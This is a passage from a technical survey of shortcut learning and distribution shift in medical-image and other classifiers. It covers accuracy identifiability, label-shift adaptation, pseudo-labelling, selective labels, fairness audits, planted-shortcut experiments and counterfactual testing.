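$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times 3 = 7 \quad \text{with a marker}, \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 3 = \frac{9}{7} \quad \text{without one},$$

which correspond to probabilities of 0.875 and 0.5625.

| Film | Balanced classifier | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and marker | 0.75 | 0.875 |
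| Sign, no marker | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Marker, no sign | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.125 |

How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, both columns lead to the same decisions, which are right 75% of the time. But if the hospital treats everyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 0.4, using the balanced classifier leaves patients with a marker and no sign untreated. The same can happen with a feature such as age, which has a real connection with many diseases.

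The hospital has no confirmed diagnoses, but it can count how often the sign appears. Suppose it appears on 60% of the marked films. If $r$ is the share of marked films that show pneumonia, then

$$0.75\,r + 0.25\,(1 - r) = 0.60, \qquad \text{so } r = 0.7.$$

The unlabelled films have apparently supplied the missing rate. However, the figures 0.75 and 0.25 come from the training data. If patients reach this hospital at a later stage of illness, the sign may now appear in 85% of those with pneumonia. The same count then gives

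$$0.85\,r + 0.25\,(1 - r) = 0.60, \qquad \text{so } r \approx 0.583.$$

A marked film without the sign now has a 22% chance of showing pneumonia instead of 44%, and the balanced classifier is right on 81% of marked films instead of 75%. The hospital cannot tell from the films which of the two cases is true. Collecting more films would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the hospital cannot determine two unknowns from that one number.

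### Accuracy is as hard to identify as the right answers

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume the auditor knows the exact distribution of inputs and labels in training, $p_s(x, y)$, and the exact distribution of inputs in use, $p_t(x)$, which is more than any real auditor knows. Their Proposition 1 states that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in use is identifiable if and only if this information, together with any assumptions about how the data changed, uniquely determines the conditional distribution $p_t(y \mid x)$.

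One direction is simple. If the auditor knows how probable each label is for every input, the accuracy of any classifier follows by averaging. For the other direction, suppose two candidate distributions $p$ and $p'$ both fit everything the auditor knows. Build a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever $p$ gives pneumonia a higher probability than $p'$ does, and "pneumonia" wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. Its error rate under $p$ exceeds its error rate under $p'$ by

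$$\int \left| p(y = 1 \mid x) - p'(y = 1 \mid x) \right| p_t(x)\, dx,$$

which is positive if the candidates differ on inputs that actually occur. The auditor's data are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can give the right error rate in both. Anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier would already know enough to construct the best one.

The condition "without assumptions about the classifier" matters because the differences can cancel out for a particular classifier. For example, on marked films of which 60% have the sign, the classifier that follows the sign would keep the same accuracy if the true chance of pneumonia were 2 percentage points higher among films with the sign and 3 points higher among those without it. The gain and the loss would both be 1.2 points. But an auditor cannot know that this has happened without labels or a further assumption.

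It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two standard assumptions. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label given the input does not. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. The marked films give different answers under the two. Under covariate shift, a film with the sign still has a 75% chance of showing pneumonia and a film without it a 25% chance, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%. Under label shift it is 70%, as calculated above. A classifier that calls every marked film pneumonia is therefore right on either 55% or 70% of them. (Garg and colleagues state that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, since the classifier that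 follows the sign is right 75% of the time under both.)

Auditors can still get useful estimates when the method happens to suit the change in the data. Garg and colleagues use labelled data like the training data to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. They then estimate the error rate in use as the share of unlabelled cases below the same threshold. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On datasets with subtypes absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a familiar class, they were off by an average of between 6.6 and 18.3 points.

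They also prove that the method works in a simple model of a shortcut. In this model, the core feature determines the label, but the classifier also gives some weight to a shortcut feature. Its errors and low-confidence cases all occur where the shortcut and the label disagree, so the error rate and the share of low-confidence cases rise together as disagreement becomes more common. The proof requires the distribution of the core feature within each class to stay the same. If the clearest cases disappear, for example because the new hospital sees only mild disease, the method can overestimate accuracy.

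### Training data cannot say which feature is the shortcut

Garg and colleagues don't address which feature the classifier ought to use. In *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022), Puli, Joshi and colleagues prove that labelled training data can't determine this either. In their construction, every case has two binary readings, A and B, and half of all cases are positive. In the training data, each reading matches the label 90% of the time, and the two readings are independent among cases with the same label.

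Two different worlds could have produced these data. In the first, A is opacity, which matches the diagnosis 90% of the time at every hospital, and B is a marker, which may match it anywhere from never to always. In the second, A is the marker and B is the opacity. Puli and colleagues list all 16 rules for turning two binary readings into a yes-or-no answer. In the first world, copying A is the only rule that beats chance at every hospital. In the second, that rule is wrong about every patient at a hospital where the marker always contradicts the diagnosis. A learning algorithm that succeeds in one world must therefore fail in the other. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem of this kind where it does no better than chance at some hospital, even though some predictor is right 90% of the time at every hospital.

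Unlabelled films from that hospital would not help. The two readings agree in 82% of cases in training, but in only 10% where the marker always contradicts the diagnosis. An auditor would notice that one reading had reversed but could not tell which. A classifier that copies A would be right about 90% of the patients if the marker is B, and about none of them if it is A.

Distinguishing the shortcut from the core feature requires something beyond inputs and labels from one source, such as a record of the shortcut feature, labelled data from several hospitals, or knowledge of anatomy. Puli and colleagues use knowledge of how to destroy the core feature. If shuffling the patches of an image makes the relevant shape unrecognisable, whatever still predicts the label from the shuffled image must be a shortcut. This inference depends on how thoroughly the shuffling removes the core feature, which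 someone has to judge from knowledge of the task.

### Adapting to a new relation between label and feature

A developer can try to learn how the marker relates to the label at each new hospital instead of ignoring it. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) does this with unlabelled cases, using a version of the calculation that gave the rate of 0.7. The method treats the label $y$ and the shortcut feature $z$ as one combined label $m = (y, z)$, so that the four groups become four classes. It assumes label shift for these classes, which means that the groups may become more or less common, but the films within each group must look the same as before.

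The developer first trains a classifier to predict the group, then calibrates it, meaning that its outputs are adjusted until a group assigned a probability of 0.8 is correct about 80% of the time. The next step is to estimate the group shares $\pi_m$ at the new hospital with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from the training shares $p_s(m)$ and repeats two steps. The E step calculates the probability that each unlabelled film $x_n$ belongs to each group, given the current shares:

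$$q_n(m) = \frac{\pi_m\, p_s(m \mid x_n) / p_s(m)}{\sum_{k} \pi_k\, p_s(k \mid x_n) / p_s(k)}.$$

The M step replaces each share with the average of these probabilities over the $N$ films:

$$\pi_m \leftarrow \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} q_n(m).$$

On the marked films in the example, the estimated rate of pneumonia starts at 0.5. A film with the sign then has a 0.75 probability of pneumonia and a film without it 0.25, so the M step gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. The next rounds give 0.587 and 0.615, and the estimate converges to 0.7. Once the shares converge, the probability of pneumonia for a film is the sum of its probabilities for the two pneumonia groups, and the network does not need retraining for each hospital.

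Sun and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays labelled for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), with the patient's sex as the shortcut feature. They trained on data in which sex and effusion were strongly correlated, then tested on 21 mixtures ranging from an even stronger correlation to a complete reversal. An ordinary classifier got steadily worse across these mixtures, while one designed to ignore sex performed about equally well on all of them. The adapted classifier matched the one that ignored sex where sex and effusion were unrelated, and did better than it elsewhere. The test sets differed only in their mix of groups, so the method's main assumption was guaranteed to hold.

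Results on standard benchmarks were less uniform. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, adaptation raised average accuracy to 95.2%, compared with 93.5% for a classifier trained on subsampled groups. On the task of recognising toxic online comments, it reached 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for an ordinary classifier without adaptation.

The method fails when the films within a group change. If the sign now appears in 85% of pneumonia patients, EM still converges to 0.7 although the true rate is 0.583, and its estimate fits the unlabelled films perfectly. The method also requires feature annotations in the training data, although Sun and colleagues report good preliminary results on the benchmarks with up to 90% of these missing. Recording more features makes it more plausible that the films within each group stay the same, but it also multiplies the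 groups and makes their shares harder to estimate.

### When nobody knows which feature changed

Adaptation by EM requires the developer to name the feature whose relation with the label has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, drop that requirement for data with a list of separate features, such as a customer record. They assume *sparse joint shift*. The label and at most $m$ features may change together in any way, but given those, the remaining features must be distributed as before:

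$$p_s(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{shifted}}, y) = p_t(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_{\text{shifted}}, y).$$

Their algorithm searches for weights on the labelled training cases that make the weighted data resemble the unlabelled data. The weights may depend only on the label and $m$ features, which the algorithm selects. The weighted error rate on the training cases is then the estimate of the error rate on the unlabelled data.

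In one experiment, a classifier predicted COVID-19 test results. In the training data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the new data, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people did. The algorithm correctly identified age as the feature that had changed along with the label, and estimated that accuracy differed by 16.7 percentage points between the two datasets. The true difference was 15.5 points. A method based on label shift alone gave 26.3, and one based on covariate shift gave 1.6. Here too, the simulated change satisfied the assumption. On employment data from different US states, where the change was not simulated, the typical error in the estimated difference was about 3 points, compared with 5.2 for both older methods.

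The answer is unique only if the features that stay fixed distinguish the labels well enough. Specifically, their distributions under the different labels must be linearly independent, meaning that no label's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. This must hold for every set of features that might have changed. A film described only by a marker and a sign has too few features. If either may have changed, neither is certain to have stayed the same, and the ambiguity between 0.7 and 0.583 returns. Chen and colleagues also found that the error often grew as more features changed. The assumption fits raw images poorly, since a new scanner changes nearly every pixel.

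### Learning from the predictions of a stable feature

The method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) needs no annotations of the shortcut feature, but it needs a predictor that is already reliable at the new hospital. This predictor uses a stable feature $X_S$, for which the probability of each label given the feature is the same everywhere. The method uses the predictor's guesses for every unlabelled case, called pseudo-labels, to learn how the unstable feature $X_U$ relates to the label at the new hospital.

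The pseudo-labels contain errors, but their effect can be calculated. Let $\hat Y$ be a pseudo-label drawn at random with the probability that the stable predictor gives, and let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ be the shares of truly positive and truly negative cases that get the right pseudo-label. Then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X_U) = \frac{P(\hat Y = 1 \mid X_U) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}.$$

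In the X-ray example, the sign is the stable feature and the marker is the unstable one. Suppose half of the new hospital's films have a marker, which means half of its patients are ill. A film with the sign gets the pseudo-label "pneumonia" with probability 0.75, and a film without the sign gets it with probability 0.25. Both $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ are then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Among marked films, 55% get the pseudo-label "pneumonia", so the formula gives a pneumonia rate of (0.55 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 0.7 for these films. Combining this rate with the evidence of the sign gives 0.875, the correct probability from the table.

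Even if the guesses are only slightly better than chance, enough unlabelled cases will reveal the relation between marker and disease, although weaker guesses require more cases. On a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour was the shortcut, adaptation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled examples from the test setting.

The formula depends on the stable and unstable features being independent among cases with the same label. Eastwood and colleagues use two fair coins to show why this condition can't simply be dropped. In one version of their example, the label is positive only when both coins land heads; in the other, it is positive only when the first lands heads and the second tails. The first coin predicts the label equally well in both versions, but the second coin's relationship to the label is reversed. Because the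 coins' joint distribution is the same in both, no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since adaptation still raised accuracy from 75% to 89% in one synthetic test that violated it.

A bigger difficulty for medical images is finding a stable feature, meaning one for which the probability of disease given the feature stays the same. If the overall rate of pneumonia rises from 50% to 70%, the chance that a patient with the sign has pneumonia rises from 75% to 87.5%, even though the disease looks the same as before. EM adaptation can handle that change, but the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

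### Selective labels

So far the new cases have had no labels. Many organisations do have *selective labels*, which are outcomes only for the people they selected. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in patients it tests, and an employer sees job performance only for people it hires. The classifier often helps make these decisions, so its mistakes affect which of its mistakes can be observed.

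Das, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback*, study an auditor who wants to know whether a lender approves equally deserving people at the same rate in different groups. The groups in their work are defined by attributes such as race or sex, but they could equally be applicants with and without a suspected shortcut feature. For decision $f$, true label $y$ and group $a$, the quantity of interest is

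$$P(f = 1 \mid Y = y, A = a) = \frac{P(f = 1, Y = y \mid A = a)}{P(Y = y \mid A = a)}.$$

The auditor can estimate the numerator from past records because it concerns approved applicants, but the denominator includes people the lender rejected, for whom no outcome exists.

Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply, the bank approves 600 of them, and 540 repay. If 100 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the bank approved 540 of the 640 applicants who would repay, or 84%. If 300 would have repaid, it approved 540 of 840, or 64%. The bank's records are the same in both cases, so it can't tell which rate is correct, even with another ten years of such records.

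Das and colleagues therefore let the auditor override some rejections and observe whether those borrowers repay. Each override costs a small amount for processing and much more if the borrower defaults. A simple policy is to approve every new applicant whom the classifier would reject until the estimates are precise enough. Their improved policy overrides rejections in only one group at a time. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no audit can guarantee a correct verdict with fewer labels in the hardest cases. On two real datasets, their audits cost about half as much as the simple policy.

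The guarantees still require many labels. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap that the auditor wants to detect, so halving the gap quadruples the number. With two groups, a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% risk of error, the formula in the proof requires about 330,000 people with each label in each group, including those whom the lender approved anyway. In one set of experiments, Das and colleagues capped this number at 1,000 to keep running times manageable.

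An auditor can do without most of these labels by assuming a particular shape for the data. For example, if applicants' features follow a normal distribution within each group and label, the auditor can extrapolate the rest of each distribution from the approved applicants. The number of overrides then no longer grows as the gap shrinks. But even on synthetic data that matched the assumed shape, this method underestimated the gap by about 0.05, with little variation between runs. An auditor who looked only at that variation would be too confident in the result.

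### Biased labels

Recorded labels can also be wrong. If the errors are equally common with and without the shortcut feature, they only weaken its apparent relation with the label. The pseudo-label formula then applies with the recorded label in place of $\hat Y$, and an auditor who knows the two error rates can correct for the errors. *Biased labels*, whose errors depend on the feature, are a harder problem.

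Suppose half of the patients whose films carry a marker have pneumonia, and so do half of those whose films don't. The doctors who label the films know that marked films come from a hospital for severe infections, so they examine those films more closely. They record 90% of the pneumonias on marked films and 70% of those on unmarked films, and never record pneumonia in a healthy patient. The recorded rates are therefore 45% and 35%. Accurate labels would give the same rates in a population where 45% of marked patients and 35% of unmarked patients had pneumonia. More films labelled in the same way would not show which explanation is correct.

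Joint balancing makes matters worse here. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked films, it brings both recorded pneumonia rates to 40%. But the films recorded as healthy include some missed pneumonias, more of them among the unmarked films. The true rates, which were equal before balancing, become about 45% for marked films and 54% for unmarked ones. A test set with the same kind of labels would not reveal the problem. The auditor needs labels from a source that the marker can't influence, such as a laboratory test or a second reading of films with the corners cropped off.

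### What a small labelled sample adds

A modest number of trustworthy labels from the new hospital can resolve ambiguities that no number of unlabelled films can. If the hospital confirms the diagnoses for 200 randomly chosen marked films, the estimated pneumonia rate among marked films has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 0.7 from 0.583 in more than nine samples out of ten, without assuming anything about how often the sign appears. Rare groups are harder to assess, because a random sample may contain only a handful of unmarked pneumonias.

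Unlabelled cases can make estimates from a labelled sample more precise. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) audited a classifier that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries. Experts had reviewed the records of 416 patients but not those of another 26,925. Within each group, Gao and Gronsbell used the reviewed patients to model the chance of depression given the classifier's score, its yes-or-no decision and other patient characteristics. They then filled in the estimated chance for every unreviewed patient and calculated accuracy and error rates from the completed data.

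The model for filling in labels doesn't have to be correct. Because it includes the classifier's score and decision, the fitting procedure makes its errors average out in the quantities the audit needs, at least in large samples. The estimates become more precise if the model is good, but may improve little if it is poor. For the most improved measure, the variance of the estimated gap between groups fell by 64%, which is equivalent to having about 1,140 reviewed patients instead of 416. For other measures it fell by only about a tenth.

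When the unlabelled patients were included, the classifier was an estimated 9.0 percentage points more accurate for non-White patients than for White patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 17.4. The estimate from the reviewed patients alone was 8.5 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 17.6. As Gao and Gronsbell point out, an audit based only on the reviewed patients would have missed this gap at the usual significance level. But the two intervals are nearly the same, and the audit examined many measures across four patient attributes, so one result just past the threshold is weak evidence.

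The method also requires the labelled cases to be a simple random sample of the whole pool, a condition that selective labelling violates. A hospital that confirms diagnoses only in patients the classifier flagged could have thousands of labels and still be unable to infer the missing ones reliably, because it has no labels for unflagged patients. Its auditor would have to test a random sample of unflagged patients too.

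## Experiments with planted shortcuts

An experimenter can plant a shortcut by adding a feature irrelevant to the task, such as a coloured patch, to a chosen share of each class. The experimenter then knows which cases have the feature, how strongly it predicts the label, and how that relation changes in the test data, all of which an auditor usually doesn't know. After training a classifier and applying a detection or repair method, the experimenter can score the method against these known facts.

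*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes experiments with random noise or small squares planted in skin photographs and chest X-rays. The researchers varied how closely these features matched the label in the training data and balanced them across the classes in the test data. The experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) also vary the cause of the correlation. In one version, the label determines a feature planted in a text. In another, the correlation comes from the rule used to select training texts. In the first version, the feature and label agree in 70% of one training set, 90% of another and none of the test set.

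### Balancing digits and reviews

Schrouff and colleagues used planted features to test when joint balancing works. In their first task, a network classified handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. They trained one network on 30,000 of these images and another on 30,000 images in which colour and label were independent, then tested both on images with random colours. The table gives these results and those of three variations.

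| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy with feature and label unrelated | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour correlated with label | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Digits, balanced, second hidden factor | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits, balanced, entangled signal | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Reviews, class-balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
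| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |

In the simple case, balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy and removed the colour from the network's internal representation. A new final layer identified the colour correctly 99.6% of the time from the first network's representation, but only 48.6% of the time from the balanced network's, which is no better than guessing.

Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross as the second hidden factor. It appeared on one side of the image for 80% of low digits and on the other for 90% of high digits. They balanced the colour but not the cross. The network relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell when the cross no longer predicted the label. Balancing the colour also left a weak correlation between cross and colour, so errors remained more common with one colour than with the other.

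In the entangled version, the noise was blue if the digit was high, if a random switch was on, or both. Label and switch were independent, so the data were balanced. But every high digit in training had blue noise, and a red image was therefore always a low digit. In the test images the colour depended on the switch alone, so half of the high digits were red. A network that had learned "red means low" would get all of these wrong, which explains the worst-group accuracy of zero. (Schrouff and colleagues' written definition of worst-group accuracy uses groups with the same colour. But a network that failed on every image of one colour could not reach 67% overall, so the figures must refer to combinations of label and colour.)

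The review task was to predict whether readers had found a clothing review helpful. The planted feature was a meaningless suffix, "xxxx" or "yyyy", on common words such as "the" and "my". Accuracy appears to fall from 0.658 with class balancing to 0.574 with joint balancing, a drop that Schrouff and colleagues consider large. However, each model was tested on data like its own training set, so the class-balanced model could use the suffix to guess the label. On reviews where the suffix was uninformative, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 0.583 compared with 0.558. Much of the apparent drop therefore comes from losing the shortcut. Neither model did much better than guessing on those reviews, so the experiment is weak evidence of how balancing would affect the accuracy of a useful classifier.

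### Several shortcuts at once

The green cross is a simple case, since real images usually contain several features that predict the label. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues planted two such features in a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. For example, an alley or a fire hydrant matches a sedan, and a forest road or a cow matches a truck.

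They then subsampled the training data using labels for the background, the object or both. The table gives accuracy on images like the training data, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both features contradict the type of car.

| Labels used for subsampling | Accuracy on similar data | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
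| Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Subsampling on the object removed reliance on the object but made the drop for unusual backgrounds 3.9 times as large. This is because background and object are independent within each class, so after subsampling the background still matches the car 95% of the time, while the object no longer helps. Subsampling also leaves the network only a tenth of the images from which to learn what the cars look like.

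Balancing on both features avoids this but keeps only about 1% of the training images, because both features contradict the car in just 0.25% of them. Losing so many images probably explains much of the fall in accuracy to 71.1%. Last-layer retraining with object labels made the background problem only 1.24 times as large, but it reduced the object drop only from 11.0 points to 8.6.

Methods that infer the missing feature annotations from a network's early errors had the same difficulty, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. One such method, EIIL, reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when it used errors from the first pass, and did the reverse when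 it used errors from the second. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a related limitation in its measure of how easily a network learns a feature. The measure rises with the feature's correlation with the label, but it misses a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of those in the validation set do. When they placed a similar watermark on every validation image, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard vision network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, was 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present.

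The evidence that repairs increase reliance on other shortcuts is weaker here than in UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures made ResNet-50 less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. The carton class has only 50 validation images, so the difference is three images. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark hardly changed, going from 25.4 points to 25.9.

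Li and colleagues' own remedy trains a separate final layer for each kind of edited image, such as images with swapped backgrounds. A small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy drop to 5.9 points when both features contradict the car, with 96.7% accuracy on ordinary images. The method needs no feature annotations, but the developer must already know which kinds of shortcut exist and how to edit them.

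### When two features always agree

If two features agree in every training case, two of the four groups are empty, so balancing is impossible. In 2026, researchers measured which feature a language model follows in this situation, mainly using Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. In one test, every text in one class was Spanish computer code and every text in the other was English prose. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on these examples, then gave it Spanish prose and English code, which it classified by language.

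They repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. For features $A$ and $B$, let $d(A,B)$ be the average log-odds with which the model classifies the unseen combinations by $A$ rather than $B$. One number per feature, its strength $s$, predicts most of the results:

$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Each feature has a strength that works like a chess rating: the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one will prevail. When strengths were estimated from the other pairs, these predictions were correct in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal representation. The language of a text and the replacement of letters by digits were among the strongest features. Lying and flattering agreement with the user were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect lies could easily learn something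 else.

A feature's strength also depends on the training method, since the rankings for fine-tuning and probes agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63). Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards it, but had almost no effect on a probe. For some pairs of features, the result also depended on how the researchers combined them. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hesitant ones sad, but learned confidence when the pairing was reversed.

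Adding labelled examples from the missing groups helped more reliably. In 69% of pairs, adding one of the two missing groups, labelled by the intended feature, was enough for the model to classify the other correctly. This generally failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one. When the researchers added a few counterexamples instead of a whole group, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. Another language model wrote most of the texts to the researchers' specifications, which may have made the features clearer than in ordinary writing.

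### Flipping a feature in generated images

All these tests require correct labels for cases where the feature and label disagree. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) instead use counterfactual edits and measure how much each one changes the classifier's confidence. A marker in the corner of an X-ray is easy to paint over, but removing a pacemaker requires a realistic picture of what lies behind it.

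Weng and colleagues produce that picture with a diffusion model, a program trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. They add some noise to the X-ray, then use the model to remove it. At each step, a second network that detects pacemakers steers the image towards one without a pacemaker, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. In the later steps, the program also restores the regions that have hardly changed, which confines the edit to a small area. The method is up to 20 times faster than an older one because it estimates the clean image directly at each step instead of running a complete inner denoising process.

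If $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's confidence that image $x_i$ shows the disease and $x_i^c$ is the edited image, the average change over $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left| f(x_i) - f(x_i^c) \right|.$$

The calculation needs no diagnoses for the audited images, although the network that recognises pacemakers needs training images with pacemaker annotations.

To validate the measure, Weng and colleagues used real features but planted the correlations. They selected training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the feature, where 50% meant balanced data. The last two columns show how well the classifiers performed on balanced test images.

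| Label and feature | Change at 100% | Change at 75% | Change at 50% | AUC at 100% | AUC at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The measure ranked the three classifiers correctly in all four datasets. But it has no obvious threshold, because the most biased chest-drain classifier scored about the same as the balanced pacemaker classifier. An auditor with only one finished model has no balanced version to compare it with. The direction of the changes in confidence can help. Removing pacemakers lowered the most biased classifier's confidence by 0.40 on average, but hardly changed the balanced classifier's average because increases and decreases cancelled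 out.

The diffusion model can learn the same correlation as the classifier. If most of its training images with pacemakers show enlarged hearts, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. To reduce this risk in the medical datasets, Weng and colleagues trained the network that steers the edit only on images of sick patients. They report that some edits still changed more than the intended feature.

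*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that takes the recorded sex, age, diagnosis and view as separate inputs. The view is the direction in which the X-rays pass through the body, and it often depends on whether the patient can stand. The generator works backwards from an image to the noise that would have produced it, given those four inputs. It then changes the view and generates a new image from the same noise.

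Ten classifiers for pleural effusion were trained on data in which the correlation between view and effusion ranged from none to very strong. Flipping the view changed 11% of the unbiased classifier's predictions and 47% of the most biased one's. The AUC on real films was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

In a separate test of such a generator, a checking network detected the change of view in 99.6% of the edited films, but a check for effusion matched the original record in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches may be errors by the checking network, but in others the edit may have altered the fluid as well as the view. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the recorded inputs and the image. Xing and colleagues accept that this is probably false for real data.

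They also used the generator for repair, adding films with flipped views to the training data. Under the strongest correlation, the share of predictions that changed with the view fell from 59.3% to 11.5%. Upsampling the rare groups did not keep reliance on the view this low. But if the same generator made both the extra training films and the test edits, part of the improvement may come from having trained the classifier on that generator's images.

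### Scoring a dataset before training

A developer can also look for likely shortcuts before training a classifier. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, give two scores to each recorded attribute $A$ of a dataset, such as the camera or the presence of a ruler. *Utility* measures how much the attribute tells about the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of all patients are ill and a marker matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, knowing about the marker reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so its utility is 0.53 bits.

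*Detectability* measures how well a network can recognise the attribute from the image. Pavlak and colleagues train a network to produce a prediction $\hat A$ for each image, always using a network that did not see that image in training. They then calculate how much the prediction tells about the attribute among cases with the same label:

$$I(\hat A; A \mid Y) = H(\hat A \mid Y) - H(\hat A \mid A, Y).$$

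The comparison within each label is necessary because a network can predict an attribute that isn't in the image. Pavlak and colleagues showed this with photographs of skin lesions by inventing an artefact that existed only in the records, where it was more common for malignant lesions. Networks predicted the artefact better than chance by recognising malignancy. Among lesions with the same label, their predictions carried no detectable information about the artefact.

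They then planted visible and nearly invisible artefacts in the photographs, using noise and image compression. The method detected 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength. The four it missed involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers trained on those images. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUC when the correlation reversed.

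*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to text and tables. When the input causes the label, it omits the comparison within each label because that comparison can create false links. For example, injury and disease can both cause death, so comparing only patients who died would create a false link between the two.

They also use utility to estimate a possible loss of accuracy. They plant an easily detectable artefact with the same utility as the real attribute, train a classifier, and test it on data where the artefact's relation with the label is reversed. In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the year and the original height and width of the image had the highest combined scores. Planted artefacts with similar utility reduced AUC by about 0.2 in this test. This is roughly a worst-case estimate, because the real attribute may be harder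 for networks to detect and its relation with the label may not reverse.

High scores mark an attribute as a risk, but they don't show that a particular classifier relies on it, or that the attribute is a shortcut. A core feature also scores highly on both measures. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and the lesion's position on the body out of their ranking because these matter clinically, which the scores don't measure. The method also needs task labels and a record of each attribute, so it can't find a shortcut based on an attribute that nobody recorded.

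### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features are usually easier to find and remove than natural ones. A square or a coloured strip looks nearly the same in every image, is perfectly annotated and has no real connection with the disease. A natural shortcut may vary in appearance, come with several related features, or overlap with the core feature. The experimenter also knows what to look for, so a high detection rate for planted squares doesn't predict how often a method will find a shortcut that nobody suspects. The experimenter also decides how the feature and the label are related in the test data, so the results cannot show how they are related at a real hospital.

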